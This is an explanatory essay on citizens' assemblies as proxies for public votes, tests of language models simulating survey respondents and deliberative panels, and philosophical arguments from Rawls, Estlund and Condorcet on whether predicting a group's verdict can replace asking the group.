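If the right answer is whatever the whole electorate would vote for, a government can check a citizens' assembly's verdict by holding a public vote. The assembly is then a proxy, a cheaper way to estimate the result of that vote. An opinion poll is another proxy, and costs far less.

A citizens' assembly can cost more than a million euros, but that is still cheap compared with a public vote. Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, spent €3.4 million just on informing voters about two referendum questions in March 2024, according to its *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024).

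Ireland and Canada have held several popular votes after a panel recommended a change. Most of the Irish panel figures in this table come from Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*. The Irish vote results are official and exclude spoiled ballots.

| Vote | What the panel decided | Public vote for change |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, Ireland, 2015 | 79% in favour | 62.1% |
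| Presidential candidates from age 21, Ireland, 2015 | 50% in favour, 47% against | 26.9% |
| Abortion, Ireland, 2018 | 64% for access without restriction as to reasons | 66.4% |
| Removing the offence of blasphemy, Ireland, 2018 | 61% against keeping the offence as it was | 64.9% |
| Wider definition of the family, Ireland, 2024 | Recommended a change, in different words | 32.3% |
| Support for care, Ireland, 2024 | Recommended a stronger version | 26.1% |
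| New electoral system, British Columbia, 2005 | Recommended it | 58% (60% needed) |
| New electoral system, Ontario, 2007 | Recommended it | 37% (60% needed) |
| Ranked ballots, Yukon, 2025 | Recommended them by consensus | 56% |

In five of the nine cases, most voters agreed with the panel.

### How precise is a panel of 99?

If *n* people drawn at random answer a question, and a share *s* of them say yes, the 95% margin of error is

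$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For 99 people who split 64% to 36%, the margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points either way, so public support could be anywhere from about 54% to 74%. The margin on the abortion ballot was slightly wider, at just over 10 points, because it rests on 81 votes. Her.ie reported 52 votes to 29, with six members preferring not to give an opinion. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of 3 points.

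A margin of error of 10 points is small enough to pick the winner when the vote isn't close. If the sample were random, a 64–36 split would leave well under a 1% chance that the majority was on the other side. A 50–47 split would be only a little more informative than a coin toss.

But some of the gaps in the table are much too big to be explained by sampling error. If 27% of the public wanted younger presidential candidates, a random panel of that size would almost never split evenly.

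### Two Irish votes on the same day

Both 2015 questions came from the Constitutional Convention, which had 66 citizens chosen by lot and 33 elected politicians. The Convention's vote on same-sex marriage matched the referendum outcome but overestimated public support by 17 points, about twice the margin of error. Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015* gives the result as 1,201,607 votes in favour and 734,300 against.

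The politicians could account for much of that gap. In the extreme case where all 33 attended and voted yes, about 68% of the citizens would have been in favour. The margin of error for a sample of 66 people is 11 points. The public also had two more years to change its mind before the referendum.

The presidential-age proposal came from the same panel and went to almost exactly the same voters on the same day, yet it lost by 1,412,602 votes to 520,898 (Referendum.ie). Parliament had asked the Convention about shortening the president's term. The members rejected that and, on their own initiative, proposed lowering the minimum age for candidates. Doyle and Walsh call the amendment trivial and doubt that panels can create public demand for a reform where none exists. An opposition politician complained that the governing parties were "completely absent" from the campaign (The Journal, 2015).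 The panel's narrow yes may have fairly reflected how 99 people felt after a weekend on the presidency, but it was a poor guide to how voters would feel when nobody had given them a reason to care.

### Three figures on abortion

Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion is the usual example of an assembly that was ahead of the public. Involve's *The Citizens' Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum* (2018) cites a May 2017 opinion poll in which 23% of people wanted abortion to be legal in all circumstances. A month before the poll, 64% of the assembly had voted for terminations without restriction, and a year after it, 66.4% voted yes in the referendum. Involve concludes that the public came to agree with the assembly once it had considered the matter properly.

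However, the three figures come from different questions. The Citizens' Assembly's draft ballot listed eight reasons for an abortion, and for each one members could choose never, up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks or no time limit. Of the 52 members who accepted abortion without restriction as to reasons, 25 wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 23 wanted 22 weeks and only four wanted no limit. If people in the poll took "all circumstances" to include late pregnancy, the comparable figure for the assembly is about 5%, below the poll's 23%.

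Voters in the referendum answered yet another question. According to Referendum.ie, they were deciding whether to replace the constitutional right to life of the unborn with the sentence "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." Voters knew that the government had published a plan for such a law. But someone who wanted abortion to be legal only after rape or for health reasons could still have voted yes, because the existing clause prohibited abortion in those cases too.

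The assembly had also voted on the constitution itself, in ballots that were closer to the referendum question. Members voted 79 to 12 (87%) against keeping the clause in full. They later voted 51 to 38 (57%) to replace it with a clause that let parliament legislate, which is very nearly what the referendum proposed, though some of the 38 may have wanted legal abortion by another route. Someone could have used any of these figures as a forecast, but the well-known 64% was closest to the referendum result.

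Ordinary polls with the right question predicted the referendum result just as well as the assembly did. Thirteen polls before the vote put support for changing the constitution at 65% on average, and an exit poll reported by The Irish Times put it at 68%. As a forecast of this vote, the assembly added very little to a much cheaper poll.

The assembly may have mattered more for its political influence. Doyle and Walsh, who advised the assembly, argue that it put abortion on request on the political agenda and helped politicians agree on a form of words. Courant's *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* recounts that Leo Varadkar, then the head of government, first said he didn't know whether the public would go as far as the assembly. If the assembly's vote made a referendum more likely, it was useful even though it wasn't an especially precise measurement.

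### Two readings of the 2024 defeats

In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that followed a citizens' assembly on gender equality. One would have extended the constitution's definition of the family to "other durable relationships". The other would have replaced a clause about women's duties in the home with one about care. RTÉ (2024) reports that the care amendment drew the largest No vote in the history of Irish referendums and the family amendment the third-largest. The second-largest was in the 2015 vote on presidential candidates, so all three came after a panel had asked for some such change.

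On one reading, the government put a different proposal to voters from the one the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality had recommended. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community. In the Oireachtas' *Final Report on Unfinished Democracy* (2022), a parliamentary committee drafted wording to carry out the assembly's constitutional recommendations. The government instead wrote its own text, which would only have required the state to "strive to support" care, and only care within families (Glennon, 2024, *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*). Farrell, in *The debate*, a pair of opinion pieces in the Irish Times, argues that ignoring the assembly's version contributed to the defeats, but accepts that nobody will ever know whether that version would have passed.

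Eoin O'Malley, who wrote the opposing piece, thinks the assembly was out of step with the country and says it never produced specific wording, so the government had little to ignore. O'Malley's bigger complaint is that Parliament had asked the members to "advance gender equality", which almost nobody opposes, and that nobody properly challenged the specialists who advised them. The abortion assembly, by contrast, had a hard question on which reasonable people disagreed.

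A survey by the electoral commission helps somewhat in choosing between these readings. The family amendment would have passed if about 26% of No voters had voted Yes. In the survey, 38% of No voters said their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined. If seven in ten of that group would have accepted a clearer text, the amendment would have passed. The care amendment needed about 32% of No voters to switch, and only 24% called its wording unclear. Even if all of them had switched, it would have lost with 44% of the vote.

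So bad drafting could explain the family result, but unclear wording alone can't explain the care result. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because a voter might have found the wording clear and still thought "strive" promised carers too little, and people often give reasons they have just heard in the campaign.

A panel's proposal can still pass a public vote after the government changes it. On blasphemy, 53% of the Convention wanted to replace the offence with a ban on incitement to religious hatred, and only 38% wanted to remove it altogether. The government proposed simple removal, and voters approved it by 951,650 to 515,808, according to Referendum.ie.

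### Electoral reform in Canada

Selection is less of a problem in the Canadian cases. Courant notes that the governments promised a referendum before they knew what the assemblies would propose, so they couldn't pick only the popular recommendations to put to a vote.

British Columbia's assembly had 160 members, all but two chosen by lot, and designed a new electoral system for the province. In 2005 the proposed system won 58% of the vote but needed 60%. The assembly had sided with the majority, but anyone who relied on its choice to forecast the outcome would have been wrong. The system failed again in 2009, according to Radio Canada International's *Yukon government to hold referendum on electoral reform in 2025*. In Ontario, the assembly's proposal got only 37% in 2007.

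Yukon's vote on electoral reform illustrates how far sampling theory can mislead. Elections Yukon's *Plebiscite* describes an assembly of 38 residents who met over four weekends in 2024 and recommended ranked ballots, on which voters list candidates in order of preference. One member told Radio Canada International that "all of us agreed one hundred per cent". If 38 people drawn at random all agree, sampling theory puts public support above 92%, with 95% confidence. In November 2025, 10,186 of 18,130 voters, or 56%, backed the change, according to unofficial results in the Canadian Press's *Electoral reform not priority, despite vote* (2025).

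Even that majority didn't decide anything, because the vote was advisory and the incoming premier stopped short of promising reform. The following April, the members of the Yukon Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform were still writing to the premier in support of the change (*Support for Implementing Ranked Balloting in Elections*, 2026).

### Errors that a bigger panel wouldn't fix

The margin of error is valid only if everyone invited is equally likely to take part. Suppose the public is evenly split on a reform, but its supporters are one and a half times as likely as its opponents to accept an invitation. The panel will then be 60% in favour on average, whether it has 99 members or 9,900. Matching the panel to the population, as Ireland did, corrects for this bias only to the extent that features such as age and region correlate with people's views.

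Deliberation makes the comparison even harder, because an assembly exists partly to change its members' minds. It might accurately show what the public would think after five weekends of study, but not what people think after reading a leaflet. A deliberative poll, such as South Korea's in 2017, surveys the same people before and after they discuss the issue, so it can at least separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of who attended. Most members of the Irish abortion assembly favoured a more liberal law from the start, and the assembly moved further in that direction over time.

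In the 2024 campaign, the electoral commission had 13 weeks from the publication of the amendments to polling day, including Christmas, and some households got their information booklet only three days before the vote. Turnout was 44%, compared with 64% in the abortion referendum. Because many adults don't vote, a panel that matches the adult population may differ from the people who do.

The panel can also affect the vote it is supposed to predict. Courant cites surveys in which people who knew about an assembly were more likely to support its recommendations. The assembly may have persuaded them, or people who already agreed may have paid more attention to it. O'Malley mentions an exit poll in which only 1% of voters gave the abortion assembly as a reason for their choice. Researchers at Yukon University planned a survey on whether knowing about the assembly there influenced people's votes.

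A further problem in Ireland is that the government chooses which recommendations reach a ballot. Doyle and Walsh counted 28 recommendations for constitutional change from the first two official panels. Four went to a referendum and three passed. The successful ones concerned issues where there was already pressure for reform, and none went against what the government wanted. The Convention voted 85% for stronger economic and social rights and 83% for letting citizens propose laws. Neither proposal went to a referendum, so nobody knows how well those votes matched public opinion.

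Doyle and Walsh also mention in passing that, as of 2020, Irish voters had never approved an amendment that the main opposition party opposed. That party's position may be the cheapest proxy for a public vote.

### When to ask the panel first

Like any other query, a proxy such as a poll or citizens' assembly is worth using only if some result would change what happens next. The result could lead to cancelling the full vote, holding one that wouldn't otherwise have taken place, or changing what goes on the ballot.

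Suppose there is a 70% chance that voters would approve a policy. Doing the opposite of what they would choose carries a loss of 100, holding a full vote a loss of 20, and using a panel a loss of 2. The panel agrees with the voters 85% of the time, whether they would approve or reject the policy.

Going ahead without asking anyone has an expected cost of 30, so a full vote at 20 is better. With a panel first, there is a 64% chance that it says yes. The chance that voters disagree is then only 7%, so going ahead has an expected cost of 7 and the full vote is no longer worth holding. If the panel says no, there is still a 29% chance that voters would approve the policy. Dropping it would have an expected cost of 29, so it is better to hold the vote. The total is

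$$0.64 \times 7 + 0.36 \times 20 + 2 \approx 13.7,$$

which is 6.3 less than going straight to a full vote.

If a wrong decision costs 1,000 instead, the remaining 7% risk after a yes from the panel has an expected cost of 70. The full vote is then worthwhile whatever the panel says, so the 2 spent on the panel is wasted. It is also wasted at the original stakes if the panel agrees with the voters only 60% of the time, because a yes then leaves a 22% chance of error.

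Like the earlier break-even figures, this sum leaves out public acceptance of the decision. It also leaves out objections to letting a panel decide for everyone else, such as the philosopher Cristina Lafont's.

The example doesn't apply to Irish constitutional amendments, because the law requires a referendum, which a panel can't replace. A poll or citizens' assembly can still prevent a referendum that would fail, or improve the wording. Before the 2024 votes, a survey of a few thousand people might have revealed the problem with the phrase "durable relationships" while there was time to change it. Such a survey would have been more useful than another estimate of support for gender equality.

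### What nine cases can establish

In the example, skipping the full vote after the panel says yes makes sense only if the chance that voters agree is above 80%. So far, voters have agreed in five of nine cases, or 56%. If the nine cases were independent draws, the 95% confidence interval would run from 21% to 86%, so the true rate could be below 50% or above the 80% threshold.

The nine votes aren't independent, either. The two in 2015 shared a panel and a polling day, as did the two in 2024, and three of the nine were about electoral reform in Canada. The score also depends on how one classifies the ambiguous cases. Leaving out the two 2024 votes, because voters never saw the assembly's own proposal, raises it to five out of seven, with an interval from 29% to 96%. Counting British Columbia as a miss, because the reform failed, lowers it again.

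All nine panels wanted change, so we can't tell from this record how often voters agree with a panel that opposes it. The Convention rejected some ideas, including the shorter presidential term, but those never went to a vote. A forecaster who ignored the panels and always predicted a yes would have had the same score. By RTÉ's count, that forecaster would have been right in about seven out of ten Irish referendums before 2024.

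It would take 14 agreements in a row to be 95% confident that voters side with a panel's yes more than 80% of the time. At a rate of nine votes in twenty years, that would take about 30 years.

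## Tests of language models standing in for a public

Even a small citizens' jury takes weeks to meet, and an AI may need an answer the same day. One proposal is for the AI to simulate the group by having a model predict each member's answer, then counting the predictions as votes. The vote-prediction models described earlier learn from real votes or past verdicts, whereas a simulated public could in principle answer a question that nobody has voted on.

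### A model for every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built an early system of this kind to choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody will die whatever it does. They built it from 18 million answers that 1.3 million people gave on Moral Machine, a website where visitors see two possible outcomes of such an accident and choose the preferable one.

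From each person's answers, the researchers estimated a set of weights $\beta$ for 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of pregnant women or dogs involved and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. If *x* and *z* are the features of two outcomes, the probability that this voter prefers *x* is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns equal scores into a probability of 50% and a lead of 1 into 84%.

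Polling 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so the researchers averaged their weights into a single model. The car picks the outcome that this model scores highest. Averaging can override a majority. If two voters each put outcome A ahead by 1 and a third puts B ahead by 3, B has the higher average score, even though A would win a vote. But in the Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same winner as a simulated vote in 98.2% of tests with two outcomes and 95.1% of tests with ten.

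Those figures compare one model with a vote among 1.3 million other models. Nobody knows how the people would have voted on the test cases, so the figures don't measure agreement with a real vote. Each person had also answered only about 14 questions. In a separate test with invented voters, 30 answers each were enough to find the right winner among five options 84% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where many of the few dozen voters answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

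### Agents built from interviews

Language models make it possible to skip most of those questions. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon samples", in which a language model reads demographic profiles and answers survey questions as the people described. These samples could reproduce some overall results of real surveys, but predicting what a particular person will say is harder.

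In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then asked a language model to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each participant would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most of the simulations.

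| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic profile was barely more useful than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Interviews helped a lot, and the best agents came close to matching how consistently people repeat their own answers. A statistical model without a language model also reached 72.6%, but it needed other people's answers to each question, so the agents' main advantage is on new questions. Richer profiles didn't help the agents predict choices in economic games with real money.

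These results are often summed up as "85%". *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadian adults would judge their country's AI strategy, cites that figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that it comes from the study's original version and means that the models matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own, not that they matched 85% of answers.

A prediction of a group's verdict can be right despite many individual errors if they cancel out. Suppose 60% of a group would vote yes and the agents get 27% of the members wrong. If they misjudge yes and no voters at the same rate, they predict 55% yes, still a majority. If they misjudge only yes voters, they predict 33%. Shared bias therefore matters more than individual accuracy, and the interviews and survey answers together removed only about half of the bias in average answers.

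Anyone who can interview the members of an assembly for two hours could also ask them the question directly. The interviews would be worthwhile only if the agents built from them answered many later questions.

### Replaying South Korea's nuclear poll

South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed people before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session. Among those who picked a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57.0%, then 59.3%, then 59.2%.

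Although these figures were steady, the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, and support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of everyone surveyed.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) replayed the poll with six language models. For each model, they created 498 agents, each given the age, sex, province, occupation and party from one real person's record in the first survey. The researchers picked records that matched the panel's first opinions, but in the main test they didn't tell the agents those opinions. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

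This table gives the share in favour of resuming among those who picked a side. The last two columns are variations on the discussion.

| | First survey | After the information | After discussion | After talking alone | After discussion, if told the person's real first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
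| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% |

The agents started anywhere from 29% to 89%, and all six models ended with a majority for halting construction, but the real panel recommended resuming it. The agents were better at ranking groups. Where two real groups, such as men and women, differed by more than five points in the first survey, the agents identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. But their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

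The models' starting opinions were also poor on topics other than nuclear power. Jang and colleagues had models answer eight questions from national surveys on the environment and the low birth rate, using 640 invented Korean profiles. The models' answers differed from the public's by 23 to 31 points on average and were far too uniform. For example, all of GPT-6 Sol's agents preferred flexible work to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Adding a life story to the demographic profile made no difference.

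### Agents who never heard one another

In the "talking alone" control, each agent made the same number of contributions but saw only its own earlier ones. The results were within nine points of those after a real exchange between agents. On the eight policy questions, agents changed sides in 41–50% of cases when they debated and 39–44% when they talked alone. Hearing other agents had some effect, mostly on the question that had divided them most at the start, but most of the changes in position didn't depend on it.

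There was little sign of this in the transcripts. Two other language models rated GPT-6 Sol's debates on the policy questions as respectful and increasingly responsive to earlier points. But debates in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as the others on almost every measure.

In another test, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label on it. Among GPT-6 Sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the label said the argument was their own, 75% when there was no label, 34% when the label attributed it to an expert and 18% when the label attributed it to another participant. All six models were swayed less by an argument attributed to another participant than by an unlabelled one. A simulated assembly of such agents would largely leave out the members' influence on one another, which is a large part of what distinguishes an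 assembly from a poll.

When the agents were told their real counterparts' first answers, five of the six models produced a majority for resuming, mostly because 88–100% of the agents who received an answer ended on the same side as that answer. A forecast that repeated the first survey's 57.0% would have been off by 2.2 points, while these agents were off by 5 to 16. That forecast would fail if discussion changed the balance between the sides, so a poll where this happened would be a more interesting test for the agents.

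All six models correctly gave the real poll's result when the researchers asked them directly. Recall of that result doesn't explain their errors, since giving the reactors a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel and moved three models further away.

The study has several limits. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, and most of the models were small and cheap. The profiles had only five facts, and roughly similar profiles gave Park and colleagues' agents almost no advantage over always guessing the most common answer. The study's agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, whereas the real panel spent three days with expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators. Stronger models with richer profiles might start much closer to the public's views. Park and colleagues' results support this possibility for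 opinions at a single moment, but their agents didn't deliberate, so the results don't show whether agents with richer profiles would change their minds as people do.

### How many people a model is worth

Running more agents wouldn't have fixed these results, because it gives a more precise estimate of the model's average, not the public's. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) turn this problem into a measure of quality.

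In one illustration, 40% of people would say yes to a question, but the model says yes 60% of the time. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With 18 or more, it is narrow but misses the true 40%. The method takes many questions with known human answers and finds the largest number of simulated answers per question at which the intervals still contain the human result for nearly all the questions. After a correction for how much the researchers widened the intervals, this number estimates how many randomly chosen people would provide as much information as the model.

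For a single yes-or-no question, a similar conversion follows from the margin-of-error formula for polls. If the model's share is *s* and it is off by *d*, its error is as large as the margin of error for

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

people. GPT-6 Sol's final 44.2% in the Shin-Kori replay was 15 points too low, which is the margin for about 42 people, although 498 agents took part. For DeepSeek V4.1, the figure is about 10.

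Huang and colleagues tested eight older models on two sets of questions. On American opinion questions, GPT-4o ranked first and was about as informative as a poll of 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer GPT-5 mini ranked below all three. On predicting how often school pupils would answer mathematics questions correctly, no model matched a poll of more than about 20 people. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, compared with about 10 for a 99-member assembly. A model like GPT-4o could therefore identify the winner of a lopsided vote but not of a close one.

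The measure applies to a new question only if it resembles the ones used to set it. It also needs a lot of them. With *m* past questions, the proof guarantees that a nominal 95% interval covers the truth with a probability of at least about

$$0.95 - \sqrt{2/m}.$$

The figure is 85% for 200 questions, but it would be 48% for the nine Irish and Canadian votes that followed a panel's recommendation. The method therefore suits pollsters, who ask hundreds of similar questions a year, better than designers who want to predict citizens' assemblies.

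### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few real answers to correct many predicted ones. Suppose a city has agents for 10,000 residents, and 68% of the agents say yes to a proposal. The city then asks 200 random residents from this group. Of these, 55% say yes, but 67% of their agents had said yes. The agents are about 12 points too favourable, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 residents is 68 − 12 = 56%.

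The correction removes the agents' shared bias whatever its cause. How much precision it adds depends on how often the agents are wrong about individuals:

| | Agents wrong about 14% of people | Agents wrong about 27% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error from the 200 answers alone | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| Margin after the correction | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Equivalent number of real answers | 380 | 190 |

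The second column uses roughly the error rate of Park and colleagues' best prompted agents. At that rate, the agents' mistakes add more noise than their extra answers remove, so the city would do slightly better to ignore them. If it gave the simulated answers less weight, combining them with the 200 real answers would be about as accurate as having 250 real answers.

This works well for polls, because people can answer by themselves in a few minutes. For an assembly, the real answers would have to come from people who had already deliberated, so somebody would still have to convene a group.

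### Where simulation has worked better

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, had more success by giving the model a much easier task. The model receives the national result for a survey question and predicts how a group, such as women or people over 60, will differ from it. Imam trained it on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 countries. On familiar kinds of opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction of clear group differences 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model. Two versions of Claude Opus did about as well when they had the same information, and were more accurate on new questions.

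Jang and colleagues' agents got the direction of group differences right less than half the time on their eight policy questions. They also had to guess the national result, which could explain much of the gap. Imam's model also did badly without a starting figure. In a simulated metro closure, it predicted that 45% of affected riders would change their behaviour, compared with 12% when it was given a standard estimate to start from. So such a model may be good at breaking down a known result by age or region, but to stand in for a referendum it would have to predict the national result itself.

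An earlier version of Imam's system also had a form of selective prediction. On an unfamiliar survey, it started from the published figure and used the model's adjustment only if a signal in the model's output passed a threshold, which Imam set using half of the survey's questions. On a transport survey where the adjustments reduced accuracy, the system used only 2% of them and avoided the loss. On opinion surveys, it used 74% and kept the full benefit. Imam founded the company that sells the system and hasn't released the model or its training data, so other researchers can't reproduce the results exactly.

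The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a language model to help people find common ground. Groups of three to five people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. The model drafted a statement that they might all support, then revised it in response to their criticisms. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The participants supplied all the opinions and criticisms, so the model didn't have to predict them. The average session took an hour and covered three questions. This is much faster than holding an assembly, but the participants heard no evidence from experts.

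Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used records of these sessions to test whether a model could take over part of a participant's role. They trained models to read a person's opinion and the draft statement, then write the criticism that this person would have written. They defined a good representative as one that leads to a final statement equally acceptable to the group's members, even if its criticism is worded differently from the person's. In tests on people and questions that weren't in the training data, replacing everyone's criticisms with those of the trained models lowered predicted agreement with the final statement little or not at all, while models without this training lowered it significantly.

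The simulation succeeded inside a group process, and it could save participants a round of writing. However, another model estimated how much people would agree with the statements, so we don't yet know whether the people themselves would be as satisfied. Jarrett and colleagues also replaced only the criticisms, after each person had stated an opinion. They recommend such representatives for simulation, not as substitutes for accountable people.

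### Choosing what to send to a real group

A simulation takes few resources to run, so by Good's theorem even a weak one is worth consulting if the AI accurately accounts for its weakness. The safest use is to choose which questions to put to a real body of people, because people still make the decision.

Suppose an assembly has time for three of an AI's 20 questions and would overrule the AI on six of them. If the AI picks three at random, the assembly will correct 0.9 mistakes on average. Suppose a simulation then flags eight questions and is right about four of them. Picking three of the flagged questions at random raises the average to 1.5, so the simulation makes better use of the assembly's time even though half of its flags are wrong.

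All six models agreed at the end of the Shin-Kori replay, and all six were on the wrong side. An AI that treats agreement among several simulations as a reason not to ask people could miss such errors. To catch them, it should also send people a few of the questions it didn't flag, chosen at random.

Simulated debates could also help organisers prepare a briefing. Over three rounds, GPT-6 Sol's agents went from giving about two distinct reasons each to giving four, and three quarters of them ended up giving reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues see this as a more promising use than predicting opinion, but they couldn't check the agents' reasons for gaps because they had no record of real people's arguments. Organisers would still need to ask the people affected what the agents had left out.

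Simulations look less suitable for testing the wording of a question. When the researchers changed the reactors' name and removed the date, GPT-6 Luna's initial support for resuming fell from 69.5% to 43.2%. Support among a real public might also change, but probably not by 26 points.

Organisers can test a simulated verdict's accuracy each time a real group meets, whatever authority the verdict has. Imam recorded a digital fingerprint of the metro-closure forecast and its scoring rule, so nobody can change either after the closure. An assembly's organisers could do the same with a simulated verdict before the members vote.

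## Arguments over predicting a collective verdict instead of asking for it

Suppose a simulation passes every such test and correctly predicts 99% of a citizens' assembly's verdicts. Whether an AI could then stop convening the assembly depends on what a verdict is for. A verdict may be evidence about a right answer that already exists, in which case a good prediction of the verdict is evidence too. But if an answer becomes right only because the assembly gave it, even a perfect prediction can't replace the assembly.

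### A cake, a trial and a series of bets

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three kinds of procedure. People who want to share a cake equally can have one person cut it and take the last slice. That person does best by cutting equal slices, so the procedure reliably gives the fair result. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial also has a right outcome, convicting defendants only if they are guilty, but no set of rules always reaches it, so Rawls calls it imperfect procedural justice.

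Fair bets are an example of pure procedural justice. The only way to tell who should have the money after an evening of gambling is to look at the bets. Whatever distribution results is fair, as long as everyone played willingly and nobody cheated. But almost any distribution could have come from fair bets, so Rawls insists that a procedure makes its outcome fair "only when it is actually carried out". If a casino predicted who would win and paid them before anyone had played, those payments wouldn't be fair winnings, even if the prediction was correct.

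The deferral rule suits the trial because the jury is a fallible expert with some chance *q* of being right. The AI should ask the jury when $p < q - c/L$.

With a pure procedure, *q* is 1 by definition, so the rule becomes $p < 1 - c/L$, and *p* can only mean the chance that the AI's choice matches the verdict. But when the AI acts alone, nobody gives a verdict, so its error is a mismatch with a verdict that doesn't exist. The rule also assigns no loss to a perfect forecast, whereas on Rawls's account the AI has skipped the procedure, which is the only thing that could have made the outcome right.

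Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, points out that what people would decide in a hypothetical procedure is a standard independent of the actual procedure. A consensus target, the answer most of a group would vote for, is such a standard, though it may look like a pure procedure. A designer who trains an AI on one therefore assumes that votes reveal right answers rather than create them. Rousseau held a similar view of voting. As Estlund explains it, citizens vote on what the "general will" is, and those who lose should conclude that they were mistaken about it. If a vote only discovers the general will, an equally accurate forecast would seem to work just as well.

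### When a group beats its members

If there is an independent right answer, a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right with probability *r*. The majority is right with probability

$$q_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{n-k}.$$

With three people who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if each person's chance of being right, *r*, is above one half, and falls if *r* is below one half.

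| Each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 16% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |

In the running example, an AI that is 80% sure should ask only if the body is right more than 90% of the time. It should therefore consult 99 people if each is right 60% of the time, but not if each is right 55% of the time.

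The theorem also requires votes to be statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another but doesn't make them independent. Members who have heard the same witnesses tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose the shared evidence is sound 80% of the time, and each member is then right two times in three. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and each member is right only one time in three. Members are still right 60% of the time overall, but a panel of 99 is right only 80% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if members erred independently, and adding members doesn't help. The AI was already 80% sure, so in this case asking the panel would not make it more accurate. If the AI wrote the briefing, its own mistakes could have misled everyone.

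The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the right answer must not depend on who votes or how. This plausibly holds for a defendant's guilt, but political questions are often ambiguous, since voters may disagree about whether to choose what is best for the public or what they personally prefer.

### What a correct forecast can't do

An exit poll does not decide an election, however accurate it is. If officials lost all the ballots, they would have to hold the election again, even if every pollster agreed on the winner.

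Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, gives the general reason with the question "what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, knowing what people should do, or what they would choose, does not give anyone the right to impose it on them, so an AI does not gain that right by forecasting better.

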